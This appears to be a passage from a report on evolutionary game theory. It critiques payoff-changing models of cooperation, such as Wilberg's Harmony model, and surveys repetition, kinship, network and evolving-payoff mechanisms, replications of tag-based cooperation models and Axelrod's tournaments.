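Jonah Wilberg used both halves of the mirror image in a series of posts on LessWrong, an online discussion forum. The first, *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, is about Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses the name of a Canaanite god for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. In Alexander's examples, rats that care about art lose out to rats that care only about survival, and companies that pay fair wages lose out to companies that don't. Readers usually take Moloch to stand for collective action problems in general. Wilberg argues that an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out the competition in these stories, because no player drives out a rival. He therefore adds random meeting and the replicator equation to the game, and cooperators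 dwindle to nothing.

That is a reasonable argument for the model's structure. It explains why a selection process fits the examples better than a single choice by two people does.

In a second post in December 2025, Wilberg looked for a model of the opposite process. In Alexander's short story *The Goddess of Everything Else*, a goddess turns the drive to multiply towards cooperation, so that cells join into bodies and people form families and trade. Wilberg modelled the goddess's influence by changing the payoffs to R > T > S > P. Cooperators then take over, as they must when R − T and S − P are both positive.

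This is in tension with an earlier argument in the same post. Wilberg points out that the payoffs in his first model describe every encounter in a whole population, so nobody could realistically escape the dilemma by changing them all at once. The Harmony model changes them all at once without giving a cause. The examples in the story plausibly have different causes. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes, while traders may behave well because they hope to deal with each other again. Writing R > T and S > P for both leaves out whatever made cooperation advantageous in each case.

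Wilberg acknowledges a closely related weakness. Because his two models are separate, he cannot say how the two processes interact or when one will prevail. A town could not use either model to predict whether its new market would end in honest trading or fraud, because it would first have to know which payoffs its traders faced. In February 2026 Wilberg turned to models with repeated meetings, networks and choice of partner, in which either outcome can occur.

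He also concludes from the Harmony model that we should favour actions that make cooperative people and organisations more successful than their rivals. That may be good advice, but it restates the condition under which cooperators spread in the model. It doesn't help anyone decide whether a tax, a reputation system or a change in the law would bring about that condition.

Wilberg defends his use of such simple models with a distinction from theoretical biology, which he traces to 1966 work by C. S. Holling and Richard Levins. Detailed "tactical" models predict better in one setting. Simple "strategic" models predict less accurately, but people can understand them completely and apply them roughly to many settings. He adds that the difference is one of degree.

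The Harmony model's problem is that it leaves out a cause of cooperation, not that it lacks detail, so the defence doesn't address it. The Tit-for-Tat model in the previous section is nearly as simple, but it includes the chance of another round, so it gives some idea of when to expect cooperation. Wilberg could also have included a cause and kept his model simple.

*Unpacking Jonah Wilberg's Goddess of Everything Else*, a reply posted on the forum the same day as his second post, objects that the goddess "somehow" lets agents earn more from cooperating, and proposes long-term dealings and dealings with kin as two possible ways. In the model of long-term dealings, partners play a fixed number of rounds, each with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. All players begin by cooperating and then copy their partner, but each plans to defect in the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds varies between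 players.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, compare a player who plans to defect in the last three rounds with one who plans to defect in the last four. The more patient player earns:

- 2 more against a partner who would have held out longer than either of them, because they cooperate for one more round;
- 2 less against a partner who also plans to defect in the last three rounds;
- 1 less against a partner who plans to defect in the last four.

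Against anyone who defects earlier, they earn the same. If everyone plans to defect in the last three rounds, a player therefore earns more by starting one round sooner, and cooperation begins to unravel from the end. But suppose the plans vary, so that 40 per cent of partners cooperate for longer, 10 per cent plan to defect in the last three rounds and 10 per cent in the last four. The more patient player earns 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 more on average. Whether cooperation unravels depends on how much players differ. The reply attributes these differences to mutation or to chance in how players carry out their plans.

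This is an improvement on the Harmony payoffs, because each round is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and the result depends on something that could vary between populations. But the reply is only a sketch, since it uses algebra without simulations, and the starting rule of copying one's partner is itself a favourable assumption. Wilberg answered in the comments that he was already heading in broadly the same direction, but that the reply was more complicated than necessary. He suggested that one number for the chance of meeting a relative would be enough for kin.

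### When cooperation really does pay

Another possible defence of Harmony payoffs is that they are sometimes accurate, because cooperating can benefit the cooperator whatever anyone else does. Modelling such a case as a Prisoner's Dilemma would invent a puzzle about why anyone cooperates.

Biologists call this mutualism, and they have found many examples of it. *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation* (Beraldo and Sugden, 2015) describes a trend in biology towards asking whether apparent cooperation needs an elaborate explanation. Often an animal gains enough from its own behaviour to make it worthwhile, and any benefit to others is incidental. The biologist Tim Clutton-Brock illustrates this with the Soldier's Dilemma, in which an enemy ambushes a patrol. A soldier who fires back draws fire, but also makes the enemy less likely to overrun the patrol and kill everyone in it,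 including him.

Suppose that a soldier who fires back draws enemy fire, which raises their risk of death by 5 percentage points, and that each extra rifle lowers everyone's risk by 8 points. Firing back then makes the soldier 3 points safer whatever the others do, so this is a Harmony game, with no dilemma. In a larger patrol of twenty, each extra rifle might lower everyone's risk by only 2 points. Firing back would then raise the soldier's own risk by 3 points overall, although each soldier would be 35 points safer if all twenty fired than if nobody did. That is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Which game the soldiers are in depends on how much one extra rifle lowers the risk, and nobody can work that out from the replicator equation.

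The objection is right that Harmony payoffs can be correct, but the evidence that they are correct in a given case has to come from outside the model. A modeller can't infer that firing back has the higher payoff because soldiers do it, and then use that payoff to explain why they do it. Once someone has good evidence that a behaviour has the higher payoff, that evidence provides most of the explanation. The replicator equation adds only that the behaviour will spread, which few people would have doubted.

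The evidence also has to concern the right comparison. Suppose a field study finds that groups of animals with a lookout survive better than groups without one. The study compares something like R with P, and R is greater than P in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, so the finding doesn't show that keeping watch is better for the individual animal. Harmony requires that an animal does better by keeping watch than by feeding, both when another animal watches (R > T) and when none does (S > P).

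Meerkats show how much can depend on the first of these. Beraldo and Sugden cite 1999 work by Clutton-Brock and colleagues, which found that meerkats go on sentinel duty once they have eaten nearly enough. A well-fed animal gives up little by not foraging, so this fits the idea that guarding serves the guard, but it doesn't show that the guard gains anything. Beraldo and Sugden describe the case as an equivalent of the Soldier's Dilemma "or perhaps" of Snowdrift. The two games differ in whether an animal still benefits from guarding when another is already on duty. If it does, every well-fed meerkat should keep watch, and if it doesn't, one sentinel at a time may be enough.

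Beraldo and Sugden also doubt that mutualism of this kind is what most people mean by cooperation. A soldier who would fire back whatever the others did is not relying on them. They are inclined to reserve "genuine" cooperation for behaviour that benefits each person only if others do their part, so cooperating is risky. On that view, someone who tries to explain why strangers trust each other and ends up with a Harmony game has explained a different behaviour.

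Their own model falls between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony. Two hunters can agree to hunt a deer, and each can then either keep to the plan or cheat by chasing smaller prey that the other flushes out. Either can also refuse to take part, and then both get 0. In their simulations, a hunter who cheats an honest partner gets 3 and the partner loses 4. If both cheat, each loses a smaller amount. The value of a successful deer hunt varies at random between 0 and 9 for each hunter, who knows only his own value. In one third of cases it is below 3, so the hunter would do better to cheat even an honest partner.

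The authors concede that some economists will find it "too easy" to drop the assumption that cooperation is never worthwhile. They reply that many real problems are easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that ignoring them makes people too pessimistic about cooperation. Their results partly support them, because the ranking of the payoffs doesn't determine the outcome. If two cheats lose 2.35 each, the equations give a stable mixture in which about 43 per cent of the population keep to the plan, 55 per cent cheat and the rest stay at home. Those who hunt then average about 0.36, compared with nothing for staying at home. If two cheats lose only 2 each, the ranking is the same but the mixture is unstable, and a population that starts near it ends up with nobody hunting.

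Beraldo and Sugden assume, without measurements to support it, that honest hunting is the best reply to an honest partner two thirds of the time. They claim only to have found one way in which cooperation might emerge and persist. To apply their model to real hunters or to internet traders, their other example, someone would have to find out how often keeping an agreement gives a higher payoff than breaking it.

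## Derive the payoffs from a cause that can be varied

A modeller can repair the Harmony model by keeping the Prisoner's Dilemma to describe a single encounter and adding a cause of cooperation whose strength can vary. For example, partners might meet repeatedly, or cooperators might meet each other more often than they would by chance. The modeller can then calculate the payoffs over a whole relationship and how strong the cause must be before cooperation can last.

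### Repeated meetings

From here on, w is the chance that two partners play another round after the current one. (Earlier in the report, w was the intensity of selection.) They always play the first round, then play a second with probability w, a third with probability w², and so on, so the average number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + ... = 1/(1 − w). The average number after the first is w/(1 − w).

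As before, some players use Tit-for-Tat and the rest always defect. On average, a player's total is

R/(1 − w) for Tit-for-Tat against Tit-for-Tat,

T + wP/(1 − w) for a defector against Tit-for-Tat,

S + wP/(1 − w) for Tit-for-Tat against a defector,

P/(1 − w) for a defector against a defector.

Where everyone uses Tit-for-Tat, a lone defector does no better than the others if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

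Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), and therefore

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains in the first round, and the denominator is how much a defector's payoff drops once the partner stops cooperating. In the donation game the fraction is c/b, which gave the one-third threshold in the earlier Tit-for-Tat example. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 it is 2/4, so partners need an even chance of meeting again, which means they play two rounds on average.

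When w is exactly 0.5, a lone defector and a Tit-for-Tat player both earn 6 against Tit-for-Tat. But defectors earn 2 against each other, while Tit-for-Tat earns 1 against them, so defection spreads once there are a few defectors. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) therefore requires w to be strictly above the threshold.

Even then, Tit-for-Tat has to be common enough to succeed:

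| Chance of another round | Average rounds | Tit-for-Tat against itself | Defector against Tit-for-Tat | Share of Tit-for-Tat needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 5.7 | No share is enough |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | More than 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | More than 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | More than 1/17 |

The required share shrinks as w rises but never reaches zero, because a Tit-for-Tat player always loses P − S = 1 in the first round against a defector.

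### Meeting one's own kind

Assortment works differently. In a hypothetical harbour, fishers work in pairs, and each can spend a morning mending the other's nets, at a cost of c to the mender and a benefit of b to the partner. Young fishers copy whether their skipper does this. With probability r, a fisher's partner learned from the same skipper and so behaves the same way. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, in which a share x cooperate.

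A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, as in the definition of assortment. The average payoffs are

f = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c for cooperators,

g = b(1 − r)x for defectors,

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

f − g = rb − c.

Cooperators earn more than defectors if rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3. If one fisher in five cooperates and r is 0.5, cooperators have a cooperative partner 60 per cent of the time and earn 0.8 on average, while defectors have one 10 per cent of the time and earn 0.3. If r is 0.2 instead, cooperators have a cooperative partner 36 per cent of the time and earn 0.08, while defectors have one 16 per cent of the time and earn 0.48.

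Biologists call rb > c Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who developed the idea for genetic relatives in 1964. (The rule also has a more general form based on regression, which raises separate problems.) Among relatives, r depends on ancestry, which is independent of the behaviour. Nowak gives the chance that two relatives share a gene by descent as 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins, so with b = 3 and c = 1 selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin.

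Because x cancels out of f − g, assortment can help cooperators even when they are rare, which repetition alone cannot do. A modeller can also combine the two causes, as *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on kin selection and reciprocity, does in a single payoff table. In the donation game with ten rounds on average, Tit-for-Tat earns 20 against itself and loses 1 to a defector. If Tit-for-Tat players are very rare but meet each other with probability r, they earn 20r − (1 − r) on average, while the defectors around them earn almost nothing. Tit-for-Tat can then spread if r is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

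### Neighbours on a network

Cooperators can also end up together without recognising kin or choosing partners, if everyone deals only with their neighbours and offspring or imitators settle nearby. For a network in which each individual has k neighbours, Nowak gives the condition

b/c > k.

If b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation can spread where everyone has four neighbours but not where everyone has six. With fewer neighbours, a larger share of a cooperator's help goes to other cooperators.

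The condition looks simple, but it depends on a detailed model, which Taylor and Nowak set out. Everyone has the same number of neighbours, plays with all of them and adds up the payoffs. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with fitter neighbours more likely to win. The calculation assumes a large population and payoffs that affect fitness only slightly. It also uses a pair approximation, which tracks how often cooperators and defectors are next to each other but ignores larger patterns.

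These assumptions matter, especially the update rule. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that selection never favours cooperation if a birth comes first and the offspring then replaces a neighbour. The requirement that everyone has k equal links is easier to relax. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) let links differ in strength, provided each individual's links add up to the same total, and replace the number of neighbours with an "effective degree" that accounts for the differences.

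### What the causes do to the payoff table

Taylor and Nowak show that each of these causes turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different payoff table, which can be used in the ordinary replicator equation. They do the same for indirect reciprocity and group selection. In indirect reciprocity, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. In group selection, there are m groups of up to n members each, and groups with higher average payoffs grow and split faster, replacing others.

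Their formulas give the following results for the two Prisoner's Dilemmas used so far:

| Cause | Measure of its strength | b = 3, c = 1 | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | w | Stag Hunt above 1/3 | Stag Hunt above 1/2 |
| Reputation | q | Stag Hunt above 1/3 | Stag Hunt above 1/2 |
| Kinship | r | Harmony above 1/3 | Snowdrift from 1/4 to 2/3, Harmony above |
| Competition between groups | m/(m + n) | Harmony above 1/3 | Snowdrift from 1/3 to 1/2, Harmony above |
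| Network of neighbours | k | Harmony only if k is below 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma for every k from 3 up |

Some differences between mechanisms for cooperation appear only with payoffs other than those of the donation game. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a network in which each individual has three or more neighbours doesn't sustain cooperation under Taylor and Nowak's assumptions. Repetition still leaves universal defection stable, whereas enough kinship makes it unstable.

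The thresholds also depend on what r does in the model, so a modeller who writes "let r be relatedness" still has to explain its role. For kinship, Taylor and Nowak add r times the partner's payoff to a player's own and then divide by 1 + r, so that the two players' total stays the same. In the harbour model, r instead changes whom a fisher meets. The two methods agree for the donation game, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the harbour model gives thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 instead of 1/4 and 2/3. These are also the thresholds for competition between groups, because dividing Taylor and Nowak's group table by m + n gives exactly the harbour table, with m/(m + n) in place of r.

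Some of these tables have Harmony payoffs, which the previous section treated as a warning sign. In the harbour with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, average payoffs are the same as under random meeting with R = 2, T = 1.5, S = 0.5 and P = 0. Because R > T and S > P, cooperators take over. A reader who saw only this table might reasonably accuse the modeller of assuming the result.

But S is 0.5 because, in half of the encounters where a cooperator would have met a defector and lost 1, it meets another cooperator and earns 2. If r falls to 0.2, the same calculation gives R = 2, T = 2.4, S = −0.4 and P = 0, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Whether changing the payoffs is a fault therefore depends on whether the change comes from an identifiable cause that could have been different, such as who trained with whom. The two subtractions are most useful when applied to the payoffs of a single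 encounter. If those already favour cooperation, the added cause is not needed to explain cooperation.

### How the problem comes back

A modeller can choose w or r to get cooperation just as easily as T or S. Suppose the harbour's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a stable mixture in which the share of cooperators is

x = (3r − 1)/(1 − r).

A researcher could match any observed share x by setting r = (1 + x)/(3 + x), just as they could by adjusting T in the shovelling example. The fit would therefore not support the story about skippers and apprentices.

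The model would make testable predictions if the researcher got r from the harbour's training records without looking at who mends nets. If 40 per cent of pairs learned from the same skipper, and there are many skippers, r is about 0.4 and the model predicts that a third of fishers will cooperate. It also predicts that cooperation will die out if the harbour starts assigning partners by lot, since r then falls to zero. The researcher would still need evidence that apprentices copy their skippers, because otherwise sharing a skipper would not make two fishers behave alike.

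Taylor and Nowak argue that assortment is the consequence of a mechanism, and that the crucial question is always how it comes about. They therefore don't accept assortment itself as the explanation for cooperation, even though all five of their causes make cooperators more likely to have cooperative partners. A model that sets r = 0.4 is better than one with Harmony payoffs, because researchers could at least observe r. But it doesn't explain why cooperators meet each other, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether r would stay the same after a change in how people find partners.

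A modeller can also tune the result through w by choosing what counts as a round. Suppose two fishers work together for a season of 100 days and then part. If each day is a round, w is 0.99 on average, far above the threshold of 0.5. If the whole season is one round, w is zero and defection wins. Both descriptions fit the same partnership. The sensible length for a round is the time it takes a fisher to notice that a partner has defected and respond. Daily rounds are reasonable if torn nets show up the next morning, but not if a partner can hide a share of the catch until the accounts are settled in autumn.

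### Wilberg's unified models

Wilberg's post of February 2026 makes the repair described here. He keeps the Prisoner's Dilemma and adds one mechanism at a time. Repeated meetings give the condition w > (T − R)/(T − P), networks give b/c > k, and choice of partner gives rb > c.

The practical advice improves as a result. The only advice we could draw from the Harmony model was that cooperators should do better. With the new models, we can identify ways to bring that about, such as professional associations that keep the same people dealing with each other, or certification schemes that help cooperators find one another. Someone could test these measures by comparing trades with and without them.

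His discussion of assortment contains a slip. He writes that when r is zero the condition requires b > c/0, which is impossible, but we can't divide both sides by r when r is zero. Setting r = 0 in rb > c gives 0 > c, which is false whenever cooperation has a cost, so his conclusion that defection wins is still correct. The corrected condition also clarifies his earlier Harmony model. If c is negative, meaning that cooperators benefit from their own behaviour, then 0 > c holds and cooperation spreads without any assortment.

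A larger problem is his claim that one parameter in each model determines which outcome the population approaches. That is true of r in the donation game but not of w, because the outcome of repeated meetings also depends on how many players already use Tit-for-Tat. If too few do, lengthening relationships might achieve nothing unless someone also brought a group of cooperators together.

Wilberg describes a grid on which each individual copies its most successful neighbour, and then gives b/c > k as the condition for cooperation to survive. Taylor and Nowak's version of that condition is for a different model, in which neighbours compete for a dead individual's place and payoffs have only a small effect on which one wins, so it may not hold on his grid.

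Wilberg's treatment of partner choice is the most ambitious part, because r is no longer fixed. As people leave defectors and look for cooperators, r rises at a rate that depends on how difficult it is to switch partners and how accurate reputations are. Both are good candidates for causes, but he doesn't give an equation that connects them to r. Until someone does, a modeller could still pick whatever value of r gives the right answer and attribute it to reputation.

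A reader raised another limit in the comments, which is that choosing partners helps cooperators only if their partners get the benefits. If a factory cuts its emissions, people in polluting firms breathe the cleaner air too, however carefully the factory chooses its suppliers. The reader thought such cases need punishment, rewards or bargains outside the game. Wilberg accepted the point and said he had been thinking of games between pairs. He added that network effects seem weaker, but not absent, in games with many players.

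### When the payoffs evolve too

All of these models still take the payoffs of a single encounter as fixed. In nature the payoffs can evolve, because they depend on traits such as an animal's strength or digestion. Modellers can let selection act on the payoffs instead of choosing which game a population ends up playing, but they still have to choose which changes to the payoffs are possible, and that choice can affect the result.

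Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 individuals playing an endlessly repeated donation game, starting with a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1. A strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. When only strategies could mutate, cooperation became common. Stewart and Plotkin then let payoffs mutate as well, assuming that a larger benefit comes with a larger cost. In their main example, b = 1.25c + 1.75.

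Cooperation collapsed. To see why, compare three points on that line:

| c | b | Two cooperators earn b − c | Ratio b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 1.44 |

When most individuals cooperate, a mutant with a higher b and c earns more, so selection moves the population down the table. But the ratio b/c falls as this happens, and fewer cooperative strategies can then keep defectors out. For example, suppose a strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates half the time after only its partner defected. According to Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, this strategy can resist invasion at a ratio of 3 almost regardless of what it does after mutual defection or after only it defected. To resist invasion at a ratio of 1.6, it must cooperate less than 30 per cent of the time after mutual defection and less than 80 per cent of the time after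 only it defected. Eventually defectors take over, and the population's average payoff often falls, even though two cooperators could earn more than before.

In a second version, a cooperator facing a defector could evolve to recover part of the benefit it had missed. Cooperation collapsed as before, but then the recovered share grew until S exceeded P, which turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Snowdrift game. Most individuals then alternated between cooperating and defecting.

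The collapse depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Stewart and Plotkin report that cooperation remains stable if mutations can raise b without raising c, and becomes more common if costs rise faster than benefits. Suppose b rises by only 0.5 for each unit of c, again starting from b = 3 and c = 1. Halving c lowers b only to 2.75, so two cooperators earn 2.25 each instead of 2, and the ratio b/c rises from 3 to 5.5. Selection then favours smaller exchanges, which are also easier to protect from defectors.

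They cite marine bacteria of the family Vibrionaceae as evidence that the first kind of link occurs in nature. These bacteria release molecules called siderophores, which bind iron that any nearby cell can take up. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake system lets the cell gain more from the shared molecules but also makes it use more energy. Defectors are often common in these populations, as the model predicts. This is encouraging but weak support, because a one-shot donation game with random meeting also predicts plenty of defectors. A better test would be to measure how much extra energy a cell uses for each gain in iron uptake, because the slope of that relationship determines the model's result.

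Erol Akçay and Joan Roughgarden (2011), in *The evolution of payoff matrices*, reached a more hopeful result by considering a different kind of mutant, one that gives its partner an incentive to cooperate. They found that such mutants can invade a population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the resulting game resembles Hawk–Dove, also called Snowdrift.

A simple example, with numbers that are not from their model, shows how this can happen. The payoffs start at T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a mutant gives 1.5 to any partner who cooperates. Even if the mutant defects, its partner now gets 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. If the partner then cooperates, the mutant keeps 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, much more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Once everyone offers the same incentive, T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1. These are Snowdrift payoffs, so some cooperation survives,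 although each player would still do best by defecting against a cooperator, even after handing over the 1.5.

The incentive works only if the partner responds to it. According to *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into plowshares*, a press release from NIMBioS, where Akçay worked, the result applies when animals can recognise their payoffs and can react to incentives. That is plausible for birds that share a nest, but less so for bacteria. Akçay and Roughgarden also found that, for a large class of mutants, different payoff genes can coexist, so members of one population may play different games.

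The two papers are therefore compatible. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, mutations change how much the mutants themselves gain and lose, while in Akçay and Roughgarden's they change how much the mutants' partners gain. Which result applies to a species depends on which mutations it produces and on whether its members adjust their behaviour within their lifetimes. Biologists can investigate both questions, but they can't settle either one with these models.

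*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) presents a more recent model that derives the payoffs from a physical trait, the size of a predator. Two predators hunt the same herd, and each either stalks or chases its prey. A predator's size determines how large an animal it can kill and how much it can eat. A predator that fails can scavenge what a successful partner leaves.

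Suppose each hunter succeeds half the time and can eat 30 kilograms. A hunter only big enough to kill animals of that weight eats 15 kilograms per hunt on average and leaves nothing. If it can kill animals of 100 kilograms, it leaves enough for an unsuccessful partner to eat its fill. Each hunter then gets another 7.5 kilograms on average from the other's kills, before subtracting the costs of the hunt. Size therefore affects all four payoffs, and the game can change as size evolves. In Király and colleagues' example, the population moves from a Prisoner's Dilemma through Hawk–Dove to Harmony.

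Wilberg's two models began and ended with the same games, but here a change in body size connects the first game to the last. Király and colleagues call their example arbitrary and don't claim to describe real lions, so it isn't evidence that any species followed this path. To find out whether one did, field workers would need to measure how prey size, appetite, hunting success and the costs of hunting vary with a predator's size.

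## Look for cooperation built into the strategies and rules

A model can use Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in every encounter and still have cooperation built into its strategies or rules. In one well-known case, the result depended on the difference between "no more than" and "less than".

### Agents that could not refuse their twins

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, wanted to know whether agents could evolve to help others whom they would probably never meet again, with no memory and no reputations. Each of the 100 agents in their simulation has a tag and a tolerance. The tag is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for any visible trait, such as an accent or a chemical marker. The tolerance is a number that cannot fall below zero. Each generation has three steps:

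1. Each agent gets three chances to help, each time with a randomly chosen partner. It donates if the two tags differ by no more than its tolerance. A donation costs the giver 0.1 and gives the receiver 1.
2. Each agent compares its total score with that of another agent chosen at random, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring.
3. The offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance. One time in ten it gets a new random tag instead, and one time in ten its tolerance changes slightly. A tolerance that would become negative is set to zero.

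Agents donated in 73.6 per cent of encounters over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. Each encounter is half of a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.1. A donor always loses 0.1, so the payoffs do not explain the donations. Riolo and colleagues concluded that cooperation can be established when agents help others whose inherited tags are "sufficiently similar" to their own.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rewrote the simulation and then changed one detail, so that agents donated only if the tags differed by strictly less than the donor's tolerance. The donation rate fell to 0.0 per cent for every cost and number of encounters they tried.

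An agent with a tag of 0.42 and a tolerance of zero is the least generous the model allows. If it meets an agent tagged 0.43, it keeps its 0.1 under either rule. If it meets another agent tagged 0.42, the difference between their tags is zero, which equals its tolerance. The original rule requires it to donate when the difference is no more than its tolerance, so it must donate here, but the new rule requires this only when the difference is less than its tolerance, so it can refuse.

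Two randomly drawn tags almost never match exactly, but an offspring usually has the same tag as its parent. A successful agent therefore soon has many descendants with its tag, and the original rule forces them all to help one another. Suppose one such family makes up the whole population. Each member makes three donations and receives three on average, so it gains 3 from the help it receives and loses 0.3 from the help it gives, for a score of 2.7. A member that received help without giving any would score 3 and spread. Cooperation disappears under the new rule because it allows such an agent, which the original rule made impossible.

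Riolo and colleagues disclosed that an agent always donates to a partner with the same tag. They also reported how closely related the agents were. When a new group of similar agents first became dominant, 79 per cent of its members had exactly the same tag, and ten generations later 97 per cent did. But their conclusion was about similarity, which turned out to matter very little. Edmonds and Hales counted donations between agents whose tags were not identical and found almost none.

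Two further tests separated similarity from identity. In the first, Edmonds and Hales fixed every tolerance at zero, so that agents could help only exact matches. In the second, they kept tolerance but added a small random error whenever an offspring inherited a tag, so that relatives were similar without being identical. If similarity were the cause, the first change should have harmed cooperation and the second should have done little damage. The results also depended on what happened when two agents had equal scores:

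| Version of the model | Donation rate if the current agent keeps its place in a tie | Donation rate if a coin toss decides ties |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero | 0.0% | 75.3% |
| Small errors in inherited tags | 1.5% | 4.0% |

When a coin toss decided ties, cooperation was slightly more common without tolerance than with it. The 0.0 per cent in the other column probably arose because all tags are different at the start, so nobody donates and every score is zero. If agents keep their places in a tie, nobody is ever copied, and no agent gets a twin to help. A coin toss produces some twins by luck, and they can then help each other.

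The small errors nearly eliminated donation under both tie rules, even though relatives still had very similar tags. Edmonds and Hales therefore proposed a narrower conclusion, that "compulsory donation" to others with identical inherited tags can establish cooperation if groups of agents can copy their tags exactly. The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt had objected to compulsory donation in 2002.

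The narrower claim could still be true in some cases. Suppose a molecule on a cell's surface both marks the cell and sticks to the same molecule on other cells. A cell could not display the mark without holding on to its neighbours, so "no more than" would be the right rule. The rule would not fit accents, because someone can speak like a neighbour and still refuse to lend them anything. A modeller who uses the rule needs evidence that the mark and the help are inseparable in the case being modelled.

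### What replication can find

Edmonds and Hales found these problems by trying to reproduce the published figures. They independently wrote two versions of the program, which agreed with each other and, at three encounters per generation, with the original. But at two encounters, both versions gave a donation rate of 42.6 per cent, compared with the published 4.3 per cent.

The published description did not say what happened in a tie, so Edmonds and Hales tried three possibilities. Only the one in which the current agent keeps its place reproduced the low figure. Someone who checked only the headline result of 73.6 per cent would have found nothing wrong.

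Rand and Wilensky's *Verification and Validation through Replication* distinguishes two uses of replication. The first is to check that a program does what its author's description says, and the second is to learn whether the model is a good account of its subject, because a new version of the same idea may give different results. The tie rule is a problem of the first kind, while the "no more than" rule is a problem of the second kind, which a perfect copy of the original program would have reproduced.

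A replicator therefore also has to test the model's robustness, which means checking whether the result holds when incidental assumptions change. It helps to list first which assumptions the author's explanation depends on. Riolo and colleagues' explanation depends on inherited tags, so removing inheritance would not test robustness. It does not depend on exact copying or a particular way of breaking ties, so the result should hold when either is changed.

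The length of a simulation is another incidental assumption. In a 1986 model, Axelrod let 20 agents punish those who defected, and then also those who failed to punish. He concluded that this second kind of punishment could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the model for much longer and found that, with Axelrod's payoffs, it failed to prevent defection most of the time. The starting conditions also made no difference in the long run, because mutation could eventually take the population from any state to any other. Axelrod was right about the short run, and Galan and Izquierdo point out that their analysis needed computing power that nobody had in 1986.

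### The rivals on the list

In the early 1980s Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score among 14 entries. Axelrod published the result and then held a second tournament with 63 strategies, and Tit-for-Tat won again.

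Axelrod concluded from his tournaments that a successful strategy should never defect first, retaliate when the partner defects, and then forgive. He did not choose the entries, so he could not have picked rivals to suit Tit-for-Tat. But the people who entered the second tournament knew that Tit-for-Tat had won the first, and many of them wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

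Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Some programs make random choices, so the winner can vary. Tit-for-Tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program usually plays like Tit-for-Tat, but it has ways to escape from rounds of mutual retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its partner is worth cooperating with.

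The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average, which is a friendly setting for a strategy that never defects first. Knight and colleagues then changed the setting in three ways:

- They added up to four strategies from a library of 209 others, in every possible combination. Tit-for-Tat remained the most frequent winner, with 75 per cent of the tournaments that had four newcomers.
- They let 1 per cent of moves go wrong. Tit-for-Tat fell behind Borufsen's entry, which itself came only tenth.
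- They entered all 209 at once, for a total of 272 strategies. Most of the leading places went to strategies that computers had trained for the game. Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in sixteenth place.

Tit-for-Tat's success is therefore fairly robust to a few new rivals, but not at all robust to mistakes or to a very different field. The replication also revealed a programming error in the entry that originally came second, which failed to reset a running count between matches. Once corrected, the entry came twelfth, although nobody knows whether the error affected the 1980 result.

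Including every strategy up to some level of complexity is one way to avoid relying on whoever happens to enter. For example, a program might have two internal states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects. Its rules list, for each state, which state comes next if the partner cooperates and which if the partner defects. There are 16 such lists for programs that start by cooperating. Four of them never leave the cooperating state and so behave identically, which leaves 13 different strategies. Another 13 start by defecting, making 26 in total.

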